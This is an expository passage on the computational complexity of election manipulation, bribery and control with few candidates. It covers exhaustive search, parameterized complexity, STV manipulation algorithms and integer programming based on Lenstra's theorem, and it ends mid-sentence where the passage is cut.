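# Election attacks with few candidates: what exhaustive search and integer programming can and cannot solve

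## Elections, attacks on them and how difficulty is measured

Computational social choice is a field between economics and computer science that studies voting and other collective decisions as computational problems. Some of its best-known results concern attacks on elections. An attacker wants to change the result that sincere votes would produce, and may have a bloc of voters willing to misreport their preferences, money to buy votes, or the power to add and remove voters or candidates. The attacker has to work out whether these means are enough. For many voting rules, no known algorithm can determine this quickly for every election.

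Much of that difficulty comes from the number of candidates. With three or four candidates, an attacker can usually find a successful plan, or show that none exists, by trying every possibility or by solving an integer program (a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers). These methods do not always work. For instance, when some votes count for more than others, the problem can stay hard with three candidates and sometimes with two.

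### Votes and voting rules

An election has m candidates and n voters, and each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst without ties. There are m! possible rankings, so three candidates give 3! = 6. All voters who cast the same ranking form one *vote type*. A *voting rule* is a function from the submitted votes to the winner or winners. A candidate who wins or ties for the win is a *co-winner*.

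Suppose that 120 voters choose among candidates a, b and p, where p is the candidate an attacker favours:

- 60 voters rank a, b, p
- 30 voters rank b, p, a
- 30 voters rank p, a, b

The election uses the Borda rule, so each of these voters gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Candidate a has 60 first places and 30 second places, for 150 points. Candidate b has 30 first places and 60 second places, for 120 points. Candidate p has 30 of each, for 90 points. So a wins, and p trails a by 60 points.

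Borda is a *scoring rule*. A scoring rule for m candidates is a list of whole numbers α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ, and a candidate earns αᵢ points from each voter who ranks that candidate in place i. Borda uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0). *Plurality* uses (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count. *Veto* uses (1, …, 1, 0), so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. *k-approval* uses k ones followed by zeros. *Approval voting* uses no rankings. Each voter approves of any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

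Two further rules use head-to-head contests. In the example, a beats b by 90 voters to 30, b beats p by 90 to 30, and a and p tie at 60 each. *Copeland's* rule gives a candidate +1 for each contest won, 0 for a tie and −1 for each contest lost. Many authors use 1, ½ and 0 instead, which elects the same candidates, but variants that value a tie differently can elect others. Under *maximin*, a candidate's score is the smallest number of supporters they have in any contest.

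| Rule | a | b | p | Co-winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 150 | 120 | 90 | a |
| Plurality | 60 | 30 | 30 | a |
| Veto | 90 | 90 | 60 | a, b |
| Copeland | +1 | 0 | −1 | a |
| Maximin | 60 | 30 | 30 | a |

*Single transferable vote* (STV) works in rounds. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot, until one candidate is left. *Plurality with runoff* keeps the two candidates with the most first places and holds a second round between them. In the example, both rules must break a tie between b and p, who have 30 first places each. If the rule eliminates p, a beats b by 90 to 30. If it eliminates b, those 30 votes pass to p, and a and p tie at 60. An attacker who wants p to win would therefore need to know how the rule breaks ties.

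### Manipulation, bribery and control

In *manipulation*, the attackers are a known set of voters, the manipulators, who have not yet voted. They can see everyone else's votes, which are fixed, and want to choose their own rankings to make p a co-winner. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick posed the problem for a single manipulator in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang studied it for coalitions whose members may have different weights.

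*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) describes an invented Borda election in which one insincere vote can change the result. Of the 209 voters, 104 rank L, B, U, another 98 rank B, L, U, and the last 7 rank U, B, L. Sincere voting gives B 307 points, L 306 and U 14. If one supporter of L moves B to the bottom, L and B tie. If all the supporters of L and B demote their main rival in this way, U wins with 216 points, although 202 voters sincerely rank U last. The formal problem excludes such accidents because it assumes a single, perfectly coordinated coalition with one goal. It also assumes full knowledge of the other votes. Faliszewski and Procaccia defend both assumptions as the case most favourable to the manipulators, because if manipulation is hard even then, it must be hard in more realistic settings.

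In *bribery*, an outsider chooses some of the voters and dictates their votes. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) began the study of its complexity. In the basic version, the briber may change at most k votes. In the priced version, each voter has a price and the briber has a budget. Either version can also have *weighted voters*, where a voter of weight w counts as w identical votes that cannot be split. The standard examples are shareholders and parliamentary groups that vote as one.

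Manipulation is a special case of priced bribery. If the budget covers the prices of all the manipulators, and every other voter's price exceeds the whole budget, the briber can buy the manipulators' votes and no others. An algorithm for priced bribery therefore also solves manipulation, and any proof that manipulation is hard applies to priced bribery.

In *control*, the attacker changes who takes part in the election but not how anyone votes. The attacker may add up to k voters or candidates from a given pool, or delete up to k of them. Each voter's ranking gains or loses the candidates who are added or deleted, so an attacker who adds candidates needs to know how voters rank them. In other versions, the attacker partitions the voters or the candidates into groups for a preliminary round. *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) compares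 these attacks to familiar practices: get-out-the-vote drives add voters, vote suppression deletes them, recruiting a spoiler adds a candidate, and gerrymandering loosely resembles partitioning voters.

Each of the three attacks can be *constructive*, trying to make a given candidate p win, or *destructive*, trying to stop a given candidate from winning. The usual convention for ties counts p as successful if it is a co-winner. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) prefer this convention in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* because it avoids an often arbitrary tie-break. Conitzer and colleagues instead require p to win outright, though only one of their proofs depends on this.

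These choices produce many types of control, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) works with 44 standard ones, 20 that add or delete and 24 that partition. Some of the 44 are the same problem under two names, but a constructive type and a destructive type never coincide, whatever the voting rule. The proof uses only an election with one candidate and one voter, in which the attacker can change nothing. The candidate either wins or does not, so exactly one of the two goals is already met.

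### Hardness as a defence

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. *NP* contains those for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For bribery, the evidence is a list of voters and their new votes, and checking it means adding up the prices and counting the ballots. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm. *NP-hard* problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones but need not be in NP.

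Bartholdi and colleagues applied these ideas to voting in response to a theorem from the 1970s. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had shown that with three or more candidates, under every reasonable non-dictatorial rule, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. But finding such an opportunity might still take too long under some rules, just as a cipher that can be broken in principle is safe if breaking it takes too long. From then on, researchers treated an NP-hardness proof as a strength of a voting rule and a polynomial-time attack as a weakness.

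Bartholdi and colleagues first found that the defence fails for several voting rules. A single manipulator can put the favoured candidate first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can take it without stopping the favourite from winning, and give up if no such candidate exists. This greedy procedure finds a winning vote whenever there is one under plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland, however many candidates stand. It does not always work for *second-order Copeland*, a rule close to those chess federations use, which breaks Copeland ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate defeated. Under this rule, ranking the favourite high can indirectly raise a rival's score, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved the manipulator's problem NP-complete.

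The proof translates logical formulas into elections with many candidates. A formula with 100 clauses becomes an election with 3,252 candidates: 100 for the clauses, 150 for the variables and their negations, 3,000 as padding, and two more. Such a proof doesn't show that an attack is hard with three candidates, where a lone manipulator has only six possible votes and can test each of them. Bartholdi and colleagues noted this limitation for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. Conitzer and colleagues started from it and asked which attacks remain hard when the number of candidates is a small constant.

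*Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points out that it is natural to assume few candidates in political and committee elections, especially compared with the number of voters. The assumption fails when a search engine combines the results of other search engines, because the voters are a handful of search engines and the candidates are a great many web pages.

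### Running time in candidates and voters

When there are few candidates, an analysis must express running time in terms of both the number of candidates, m, and the size of the rest of the input. Knowing whether the problem is NP-hard in general is too crude a measure alone because it doesn't separate the two.

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) with respect to m if some algorithm solves it in time f(m) times a polynomial in the input size, with the same polynomial for every m. f may grow arbitrarily fast. A problem is in *XP* if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed m, but the exponent may grow with m. Every FPT problem is also in XP.

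An algorithm that needs 2^m · n² steps for m candidates and n voters and one that needs n^m steps both run in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates, but their speeds can differ greatly. With 1,000 voters and three candidates, the first takes 8 million steps and the second a billion, so a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes either within about a second. With six candidates, the first takes 64 million steps, still well under a second, while the second takes 10^18 steps, or roughly 32 years.

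An FPT algorithm can still be slow. Many of the algorithms for elections have a variable for every vote type, or for every pair of them, and the number of vote types, m!, grows from 6 with three candidates to 120 with five and 3,628,800 with ten. Hemaspaandra and colleagues concede that the constant in their FPT algorithm for bribery is too large for practical use.

Researchers argue that a problem is not FPT by showing that it is *W[1]-hard*. An FPT algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem would give FPT algorithms for every problem in the class W[1], including some that appear to have none, just as a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) lists a standard example among the W[1]-complete problems, which is to find k people in a network who all know one another, with k as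 the parameter. A problem that is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of candidates can still be in XP, and so solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. NP-hardness at a fixed number of candidates is a stronger barrier to the attacker. If a problem is NP-hard with three candidates, then unless P = NP it has no polynomial-time algorithm even for m = 3, so it is in neither XP nor FPT.

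### Large numbers and the Partition problem

Input size depends on how one writes numbers. A million takes 20 digits in *binary* but a million tally marks in *unary*. An algorithm that takes n steps on the number n is therefore linear in the unary length and exponential in the binary length. Complexity theorists assume binary unless they state otherwise.

Large numbers can appear in an election as weights, as prices and, if the input is a *compact vote list*, as counts of voters. A compact vote list gives each distinct vote once, together with the number of voters who cast it, in binary. It is also called the succinct or high-multiplicity representation. It shortens the example from 120 lines to three. If the electorate grew to 120 million in the same proportions, an ordinary list would be a million times longer, while each count in the compact list would gain about 20 binary digits. An algorithm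 that takes n² steps for n voters therefore runs in time polynomial in the length of the ordinary list, but not in the length of the compact one.

Most hardness proofs with few candidates rely on *Partition*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even total can be split into two parts with equal sums. The list 7, 5, 4, 3, 1 can be split into 7 + 3 and 5 + 4 + 1. The list 8, 6, 4 cannot, because each part would have to sum to 9 and even numbers never add up to an odd number. Partition is NP-complete. A coalition of weighted voters faces this problem when it has to divide its total weight evenly between two rivals, because no member can split a vote.

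Partition is hard only when the numbers are large. If the numbers add up to 2S, a program can solve it using a table with one entry for each value from 0 to S. The program goes through the list once and, after each number, marks every sum that the numbers so far can reach. It then checks whether S is marked. This takes about S steps for each number on the list, which is quick when the numbers are in the hundreds. For 200 numbers of thirty digits each, an input that fits on a few pages, the table would need at least 10^31 entries.

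Election problems show the same sensitivity. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, under plurality, bribing voters who have both weights and prices is NP-complete even with two candidates. They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of candidates if either the weights or the prices are written in unary.

### What an attacker has to establish first

Which method will work depends on whether all votes count equally and whether voters have different prices, as well as on the number of candidates. In the 120-voter example all votes count equally, so a plan only has to specify how many of the 60 voters who rank a, b, p should change, not which ones. If voters have different prices, two people with identical rankings are no longer interchangeable to a briber, even though the voting rule treats them alike.

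The difficulty of an attack depends on how the input lists the votes and on whether the attacker knows them. If the input has one line per voter, the attacker has time for a number of steps that grows with some power of n. If the list is compact, even going through the voters one at a time may take too long. An attacker who knows only the probabilities of the votes cannot test a plan by counting ballots and has to compute the chance that it succeeds, which can be hard even when finding the winner from known votes is easy.

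## Trying every possible attack

The most direct way to find an attack is to list every plan the attacker could carry out and compute the winner under each. This search either finds a successful plan or proves that none exists. Whether it is practical depends on the list's length. With three candidates, the list may have four entries or a hundred million, depending on the attack.

### One manipulator

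With m candidates, a lone manipulator has m! possible votes. The procedure adds each one to the other voters' votes and computes the winner. The manipulator's weight makes no difference, because a voter of weight 50 chooses from the same m! rankings as a voter of weight 1. More voters make each computation slower but don't increase the number of votes to try, so the problem is FPT in m for every rule whose winner is easy to compute.

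The list of possible votes grows quickly, to about 1.3 trillion with 15 candidates. The greedy procedure of Bartholdi and colleagues makes the list unnecessary under plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland. The manipulator's problem under STV is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited, but Conitzer and colleagues give an algorithm that examines far fewer than m! cases, where m is the number of candidates.

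In any round of STV, a ballot counts only for its highest remaining candidate. The algorithm therefore simulates the count round by round and decides which candidate the manipulator's ballot supports only when that affects who is eliminated. At each point, the ballot is either uncommitted or supporting a particular candidate.

1. If the ballot is free, find the candidate x who would go out without the manipulator's vote.
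2. Add the manipulator's weight to x's total and check who would go out now. If it is still x, the manipulator cannot save x. Eliminate x and leave the ballot free.
3. If it is some other candidate y, split the search in two. In one branch the manipulator lets x go, and the ballot stays free. In the other the manipulator saves x, so the ballot now backs x and y goes out.
4. While the ballot backs x, there is nothing to decide. Continue the count until x goes out, which frees the ballot again.
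5. When one candidate is left, record that candidate as a possible winner.

If the manipulator lets x be eliminated, the ballot can stay free, because x already has the fewest votes and voting for another candidate cannot change that.

Suppose that 40 voters rank p, a, b in that order, another 31 rank a, p, b, and 30 rank b, a, p. A manipulator of weight 2 wants p to win. If the manipulator ranks p first, b is eliminated, b's 30 votes pass to a, and a beats p by 61 to 42. The algorithm also tries keeping b in, which requires the manipulator to rank b first. Then b has 32 votes and a is eliminated with 31. Those 31 votes pass to p, who beats b by 71 to 32. The manipulator can therefore make p win only by ranking a rival first.

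*Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) gives an example with larger numbers. When three candidates remained, Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar then beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. Engardio needed 2,192 more votes to win that final round. But Engardio would also have won if Nguyen had received 798 more votes, because Melgar would have been eliminated instead and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen.

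To bound the running time, let T(k) be the largest number of steps in the search when k candidates remain and the ballot is free. At worst the search splits. One branch has k−1 candidates and a free ballot. The other has k−1 candidates and a ballot that backs x, so it cannot split again until x has gone out, when at most k−2 candidates remain. Hence

T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k−1) + T(k−2).

This is the Fibonacci recurrence with a constant added, and its solution grows by a factor of (1+√5)/2, or about 1.62, with each extra candidate. Each step takes time proportional to m + n, so the algorithm takes on the order of (m + n) · 1.62^m. With ten candidates, the exponential factor is less than 123. The algorithm also works for weighted voters.

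Some elections require this much work. Conitzer and colleagues construct one in which candidate i has i first places and the manipulator can always postpone an elimination by exactly one round. Typical elections need much less, because a single vote can rarely save a candidate from elimination. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, ran the algorithm on random elections with equal numbers of voters and candidates. With 16 candidates it took 59 steps on average, far fewer than 1.62^16, which is over 2,000. Walsh's version abandons a branch as soon as the favoured candidate is eliminated, and stops at the first success. It took 13 steps on average with 16 candidates, and with 128 candidates it cut the average time from almost two hours to three minutes.

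### Adding and deleting candidates

Control by adding or deleting candidates is NP-hard for most common rules when there are many candidates, even for plurality, as Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues note in *Elections with Few Voters*. With few candidates the attacker can simply try every set. Hemaspaandra and colleagues count the possibilities:

| Attack | Sets to try |
|---|---|
| Adding candidates from a pool of d | 2^d |
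| Deleting candidates other than p | 2^(m−1) |
| Splitting the candidates into two groups that each hold a preliminary round | 2^(m−1) |
| Splitting them into two groups, one of which goes straight to the final | 2^m |

When both groups hold a preliminary round, swapping the groups doesn't change the outcome, so only half the splits need checking. Testing each entry on the list takes one to three winner computations.

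In the 120-voter example from the previous section, an attacker who wants p to win by deleting candidates has four sets to try. Deleting nobody leaves a as the winner. Deleting a leaves b, who beats p by 90 to 30. Deleting b leaves a and p tied at 60 each, so p becomes a co-winner. Deleting both leaves only p. So the attacker succeeds by deleting just b, under Borda and every other rule in that section's table.

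Weighted voters don't lengthen this list either. The attacker does not cast or divide any votes, so the weights matter only in computing the winner. Candidate control is therefore FPT in the number of candidates, with or without weights, for any rule whose winner is easy to compute.

The same argument applies to participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a city should fund within a fixed budget, and projects take the place of candidates. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Schierreich and Sornat, 2026) observes that trying every set of projects gives an FPT algorithm in the number of projects. The total number of projects must be small, not just the number the attacker may delete. With 100 projects and five deletions, there are already 75,287,520 sets of five. Schierreich and Sornat prove that under two widely used rules, control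 by deleting projects is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of deletions, even with three voters.

### Coalitions of equal voters

Ten manipulators who each choose one of six rankings can vote in 6^10 = 60,466,176 ways. If they all have the same weight, only the number who cast each ranking can affect the result, so most of these ways are redundant. Conitzer and Sandholm pointed this out in 2002 in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, and concluded that an unweighted coalition can find its best plan in polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates.

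Conitzer and colleagues later gave an explicit bound in Proposition 1 of their paper. A plan for n manipulators is a list of m! whole numbers, one for each ranking, that add up to n. Each number is between 0 and n, so it has n + 1 possible values, and there are at most (n+1)^(m!) plans. For fixed m, this bound is a polynomial in n, so trying every plan takes polynomial time if computing the winner does.

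The bound is generous because it ignores the requirement that the numbers add up to n. For the exact count, draw n stars in a row and place m!−1 bars among them. The stars before the first bar stand for the members who cast the first ranking, the stars between the first and second bars for those who cast the second, and so on. Every arrangement gives one plan and every plan one arrangement, so the number of plans is the number of ways to choose the positions of the bars:

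C(n + m! − 1, m! − 1).

| Candidates | Manipulators | Exact number of plans | Bound (n+1)^(m!) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3,003 | 1,771,561 |
| 3 | 100 | 96,560,646 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 10 | 92,561,040 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^48 |

A computer that checks a million plans a second would need about a minute and a half for each of the second and third rows, and around 160 billion years for the last row.

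All four rows belong to a problem in XP, and they show how weak that guarantee is. For large n, the number of plans grows like n^5 with three candidates, n^23 with four and n^119 with five. Doubling a large coalition multiplies the work by about 32 with three candidates and by about eight million with four. These growth rates are all polynomial, but trying every plan is still impractical for an attacker with four candidates and a hundred allies.

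With three candidates the method is usable. In the 120-voter Borda election, p trails a by 60 points. If 30 manipulators join, they have C(35, 5) = 324,632 plans, and the only one that succeeds is for all 30 to vote p, b, a, which gives each candidate 150 points. No other plan works because each manipulator can close the gap between a and p by at most two points, and only by ranking p first and a last. With 29 manipulators, all 278,256 plans fail, which shows the coalition that it needs one more member.

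Knowing the voting rule can shorten the list. Under Borda, moving p to the top of a ballot never hurts p, so the coalition need only consider the (m−1)! rankings that start with p. That leaves 31 plans for the 30 manipulators. With four candidates and ten manipulators, it reduces the number of plans from 92,561,040 to 3,003. With five candidates and ten manipulators, the shortened list has 92,561,040 plans, so the shortcut allows only one more candidate for the same number of plans. Under STV, the shortcut can miss a successful plan. In the example where the manipulator had to save b, every ballot that starts with p fails.

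For STV, a better method is to list the possible elimination orders instead of the possible votes. With m candidates, there are only m! orders. For each order, the coalition works through the rounds and assigns a ballot to a candidate only when that candidate needs it to survive. When the candidate is eliminated, the ballot becomes available again. At the end, the coalition has either produced the order or run out of ballots. Coleman and Teague, in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, show that STV is hard to manipulate only if both the number of voters and the number of candidates are unlimited. Walsh gives the running time of their enumeration as about m! · (n + mk) for n voters and k unweighted manipulators. This time grows only linearly with the coalition's size, so the problem is FPT.

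### Adding, deleting and partitioning voters

The same way of counting covers control by adding, deleting or partitioning voters, if all voters have equal weight. An attacker who deletes voters only has to choose how many of each vote type to delete. In the 120-voter example, the types have 60, 30 and 30 members, which gives 61 × 31 × 31 = 58,621 plans, compared with about 10^36 sets of individual voters. The smallest successful plan under Borda is to delete 30 of the voters who rank a, b, p, which leaves all three candidates tied at 90 points.

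To add voters, the attacker decides how many of each type to take from the pool. To partition voters, the attacker decides how many of each type to put in the first group, and the rest go to the second. The example again has 58,621 ways to do this, or 29,311 if the rule treats the two groups alike. In general, there are at most (n+1)^(m!) plans, where n is now the number of voters the attacker can add, delete or divide.

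Exhaustive search also works for bribery without prices or weights. The briber lists every possible combination of vote totals by type after the bribery. The example has C(125, 5) = 234,531,275 of these combinations. The number of bribes each one requires is the total number of votes lost by the types that end up with fewer votes. The briber discards combinations that require more than k bribes and computes the winner for the others.

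When there are few voters but many candidates, the attacker can go back to listing every set of individual voters. Ten voters have 1,024 subsets, however many candidates there are. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) uses this method for voter control.

### When computing the winner is itself hard

The counts for coalitions and voter control require that voters who cast the same vote be interchangeable and that the winner be computable in polynomial time.

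Voters with different weights or prices are not interchangeable. If ten manipulators all have different weights, it matters who casts which vote, so with three candidates there are 60,466,176 assignments to try instead of 3,003. Each additional manipulator multiplies that number by six, so it grows exponentially with the size of the coalition.

Finding the winner is NP-hard under some rules, but Conitzer and colleagues note that this happens only with large numbers of candidates, so the need for an easy winner computation is less of an obstacle when there are few. The standard example is *Kemeny's rule*, which is based on the rankings closest to the votes as a whole. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders, and a ranking's score is the sum of its distances to all the votes. A candidate is a Kemeny winner if some ranking with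 the lowest score puts that candidate first.

With few candidates, one can compute the score of all m! rankings. Only the results of the head-to-head contests matter, because a ranking that puts a above b gets one point for every voter who prefers b to a. In the 120-voter example, 30 voters prefer b to a, 30 prefer p to b, and 60 prefer p to a:

| Ranking | Voters who disagree on a and b | on b and p | on a and p | Score |
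|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, p | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| a, p, b | 30 | 90 | 60 | 180 |
| b, a, p | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| b, p, a | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| p, a, b | 30 | 90 | 60 | 180 |
| p, b, a | 90 | 90 | 60 | 240 |

So a is the only Kemeny winner. A lone manipulator can repeat the calculation for each of the six possible votes, for a total of 36 scores.

Having few voters does not help in the same way as having few candidates. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2010) cites a proof that finding the lowest score is NP-complete even with four votes. For few candidates, it describes an algorithm that takes about 2^m · m² · n steps instead of going through all m! rankings. Placing a candidate below a given set of others adds the same amount to the score however those others are ordered, so the algorithm only needs to store the best score for ranking each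 set at the top. Ten candidates have 1,024 such sets. With this algorithm and rules that simplify the input, Bredereck solved real instances with up to 30 candidates.

### Compact vote lists

All the bounds for coalitions and voter control are polynomial in the number of voters. A compact vote list gives that number in binary, so the bounds are not polynomial in the length of such a list. Scaled up from 120 voters to 120 million, the Borda example needs 30 million manipulators, a number with 25 binary digits, and they have about 2 × 10^35 plans. Even with three candidates, each extra binary digit roughly doubles the coalition and so multiplies the number of plans by about 32. The enumeration therefore takes time exponential in the length of a compact list.

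A lone manipulator has the same number of plans to try whether there are 120 voters or 120 million, and so does an attacker who adds or deletes candidates. Computing a winner also remains easy for most rules, because one multiplication adds up any number of identical votes. It is also easy for Kemeny's rule when there are few candidates.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, show how even a much shorter search can be too slow on a compact list. They consider control by adding voters under rules that give points only for first and second place. Part of the usual algorithm tries every number of added voters from 0 to the limit, and for each number it adds the voters one at a time. With a limit in the millions of billions, neither loop finishes in reasonable time. The inner loop can be replaced with a division that gives how many voters of each kind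 the attacker can add at once. The outer loop is harder to remove, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replace it with an integer program whose only unknown is the number of voters to add.

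## Counting votes by ranking in an integer program

Enumeration computes the winner separately for every combination of vote totals, whereas an integer program treats those totals as unknowns. Linear inequalities describe which changes the attacker can make and what p needs to win, and a general algorithm searches for whole numbers that satisfy all of them. The number of unknowns depends only on the number of candidates, so an election with 120 million voters has no more unknowns than one with 120.

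### The bribery program

Number the rankings from 1 to m!, and let nᵢ be the number of voters who cast ranking i. The unknown xᵢⱼ is the number of voters the briber moves from ranking i to ranking j, and xᵢᵢ is the number who keep ranking i. After the bribery, yⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … voters cast ranking j. A plan with at most k bribes has to meet four conditions:

1. Each xᵢⱼ is a whole number and at least 0.
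2. For each ranking i, xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … = nᵢ, because every voter of type i either keeps that ranking or moves to another.
3. All the xᵢⱼ with i ≠ j add up to at most k.
4. The totals yⱼ make p a co-winner.

*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) uses a program of this form, and *Election Attacks with Few Candidates* (Yang, 2014) uses a close variant.

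Under Borda, each ballot adds a fixed amount to p's lead over each rival. In the 120-voter example the amounts are:

| No. | Ranking | Voters | Adds to p's lead over a | Adds to p's lead over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, p | 60 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | a, p, b | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | b, a, p | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | b, p, a | 30 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | p, a, b | 30 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | p, b, a | 0 | +2 | +1 |

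Condition 4 therefore becomes two inequalities:

−2y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + y₄ + y₅ + 2y₆ ≥ 0

−y₁ + y₂ − 2y₃ − y₄ + 2y₅ + y₆ ≥ 0

Before any bribes, the left-hand sides are −60 and −30.

The smallest k for which the program has a solution is 15. In the solution, 15 voters change their ranking from a, b, p to p, b, a (x₁₆ = 15), and everyone else keeps their original ranking (x₁₁ = 45, x₄₄ = 30, x₅₅ = 30). Candidate a loses 30 points, p gains 30 and b's total stays the same, so all three finish with 120.

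Fourteen bribes are not enough. Each ballot adds between −2 and +2 to p's lead over a, so one bribe closes the gap by at most 4 points, and 14 bribes close at most 56 of the 60. Only changing a ballot from a, b, p to p, b, a closes the full 4 points, so no other set of 15 bribes works. If p has to win outright, the briber needs 16, because 15 only produce a tie.

An algorithm that only decides whether a program has a solution can still find this minimum. The briber tries k = 60, then a smaller or larger value depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. For values from 0 to 120, the briber has to check at most seven programs.

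The unknowns have to be whole numbers because the briber can't split a vote. In an electorate a tenth the size, with 6, 3 and 3 voters, a leads p by 6 points. One and a half bribes would close that gap, so the briber needs at least 2. The whole-number condition makes the problem NP-hard in general, whereas without it the program would be an ordinary linear program, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve for any number of unknowns.

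Other attacks need fewer unknowns, only one per ranking. For manipulation, it is the number of manipulators who cast that ranking. For adding or deleting voters, it is the number of voters with that ranking to add or delete, which cannot exceed the number available.

Faliszewski and colleagues combine voter control and bribery in a single program, with a separate limit for each. Suppose the attacker in the example may delete 10 voters and bribe 10 more. Neither attack would succeed alone, since p needs 30 deletions or 15 bribes. But deleting 10 of the voters who rank a, b, p and bribing another 10 to rank p, b, a leaves 110 voters and gives every candidate 110 points. If the attacker can also add or delete candidates, the algorithm solves one program for each possible set of candidates.

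To defeat a candidate, the attacker solves one program for each rival who might overtake that candidate. In the example, b can overtake a with 11 bribes. Each bribe changes a ballot from a, b, p to b, p, a, which reduces a's 30-point lead over b by 3 points. With 10 bribes, a and b would tie. Candidate p would need 16 bribes to overtake a, so the minimum for defeating a is 11.

### Lenstra's theorem

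In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that an algorithm can solve integer programs in polynomial time for any fixed number of unknowns. Ravi Kannan, and later András Frank and Éva Tardos, improved the result. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) gives the running time as q^(2.5q+o(q)) times the length of the input, where q is the number of unknowns and o(q) grows more slowly than q. The bribery program has q = (m!)² unknowns, so bribery under Borda is FPT in m.

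The proof is geometric. The inequalities define a region of q-dimensional space, and the algorithm decides whether the region contains a point with whole-number coordinates. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain one. Otherwise it is thin in some direction, and all its whole-number points lie on a few parallel slices. Each slice is a problem with one fewer unknown, which the algorithm solves in the same way.

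Suppose x and y are unknown whole numbers between 0 and a million, with 0.2 ≤ x − y ≤ 2.8. The region is a long, thin strip, and trying each value of x would take a million steps. But x − y is a whole number, so it must be 1 or 2. Each of these values determines y from x, which leaves two problems with one unknown each. If the bounds were 0.2 ≤ x − y ≤ 0.8, no whole number would fit, and the algorithm could report at once that there is no solution. The thin direction is obvious in this example. In general, Lenstra's algorithm finds one by *lattice basis reduction*, which replaces a skewed coordinate system with one whose axes are short and nearly perpendicular.

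The running time depends on how many slices there are. *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming* (Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) proves that a region without whole-number points always has a direction in which the number of slices is at most a constant times q · log²(2q). Its algorithm removes several dimensions at once. *Quantum Speedups for Integer Linear Programming* (Augustino and Chakrabarti, 2026) gives the lowest general bound known on the running time by choosing better which dimensions to remove. In the table, O(q) means at most a constant times q, and every bound also has a factor polynomial in the length of the input.

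| Algorithm | Growth with the number of unknowns q |
|---|---|
| Lenstra | 2^O(q²) |
| Kannan | 2^O(q) · q^(2.5q) |
| Dadush (2012) | 2^O(q) · q^q |
| Reis and Rothvoss | 2^O(q) · (log 2q)^(4q) |
| Augustino and Chakrabarti | 2^O(q) · (log 2q)^(2q) |

Augustino and Chakrabarti reduce the last exponent from 2q to q on a quantum computer. Nobody knows whether 2^O(q) alone is possible. *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (Aggarwal and Morolia, 2026) achieves that running time for the related problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given target, under a family of distance measures. Integer programming corresponds to the measure at the edge of that family, where their method fails.

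Lenstra's and Kannan's older algorithms still have the advantage of needing only polynomial memory, as Frank and Tardos showed. According to *Space-Efficient Algorithm for Integer Programming with Few Constraints* (2024), nobody has shown this for Reis and Rothvoss's algorithm.

### Rules that one set of inequalities can describe

Only condition 4 of the bribery program depends on the voting rule. Faliszewski and colleagues call a rule *integer-linear-program implementable* if, for every set of candidates and every candidate c, there is a set of linear inequalities in the counts n₁, n₂, … that holds exactly when c wins the election with those counts. An algorithm must also be able to write down the inequalities in time polynomial in m!, though a time bound given by any computable function of m would be enough for an FPT result. The rule must be *anonymous*, meaning that it may use only the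 number of voters who cast each ranking.

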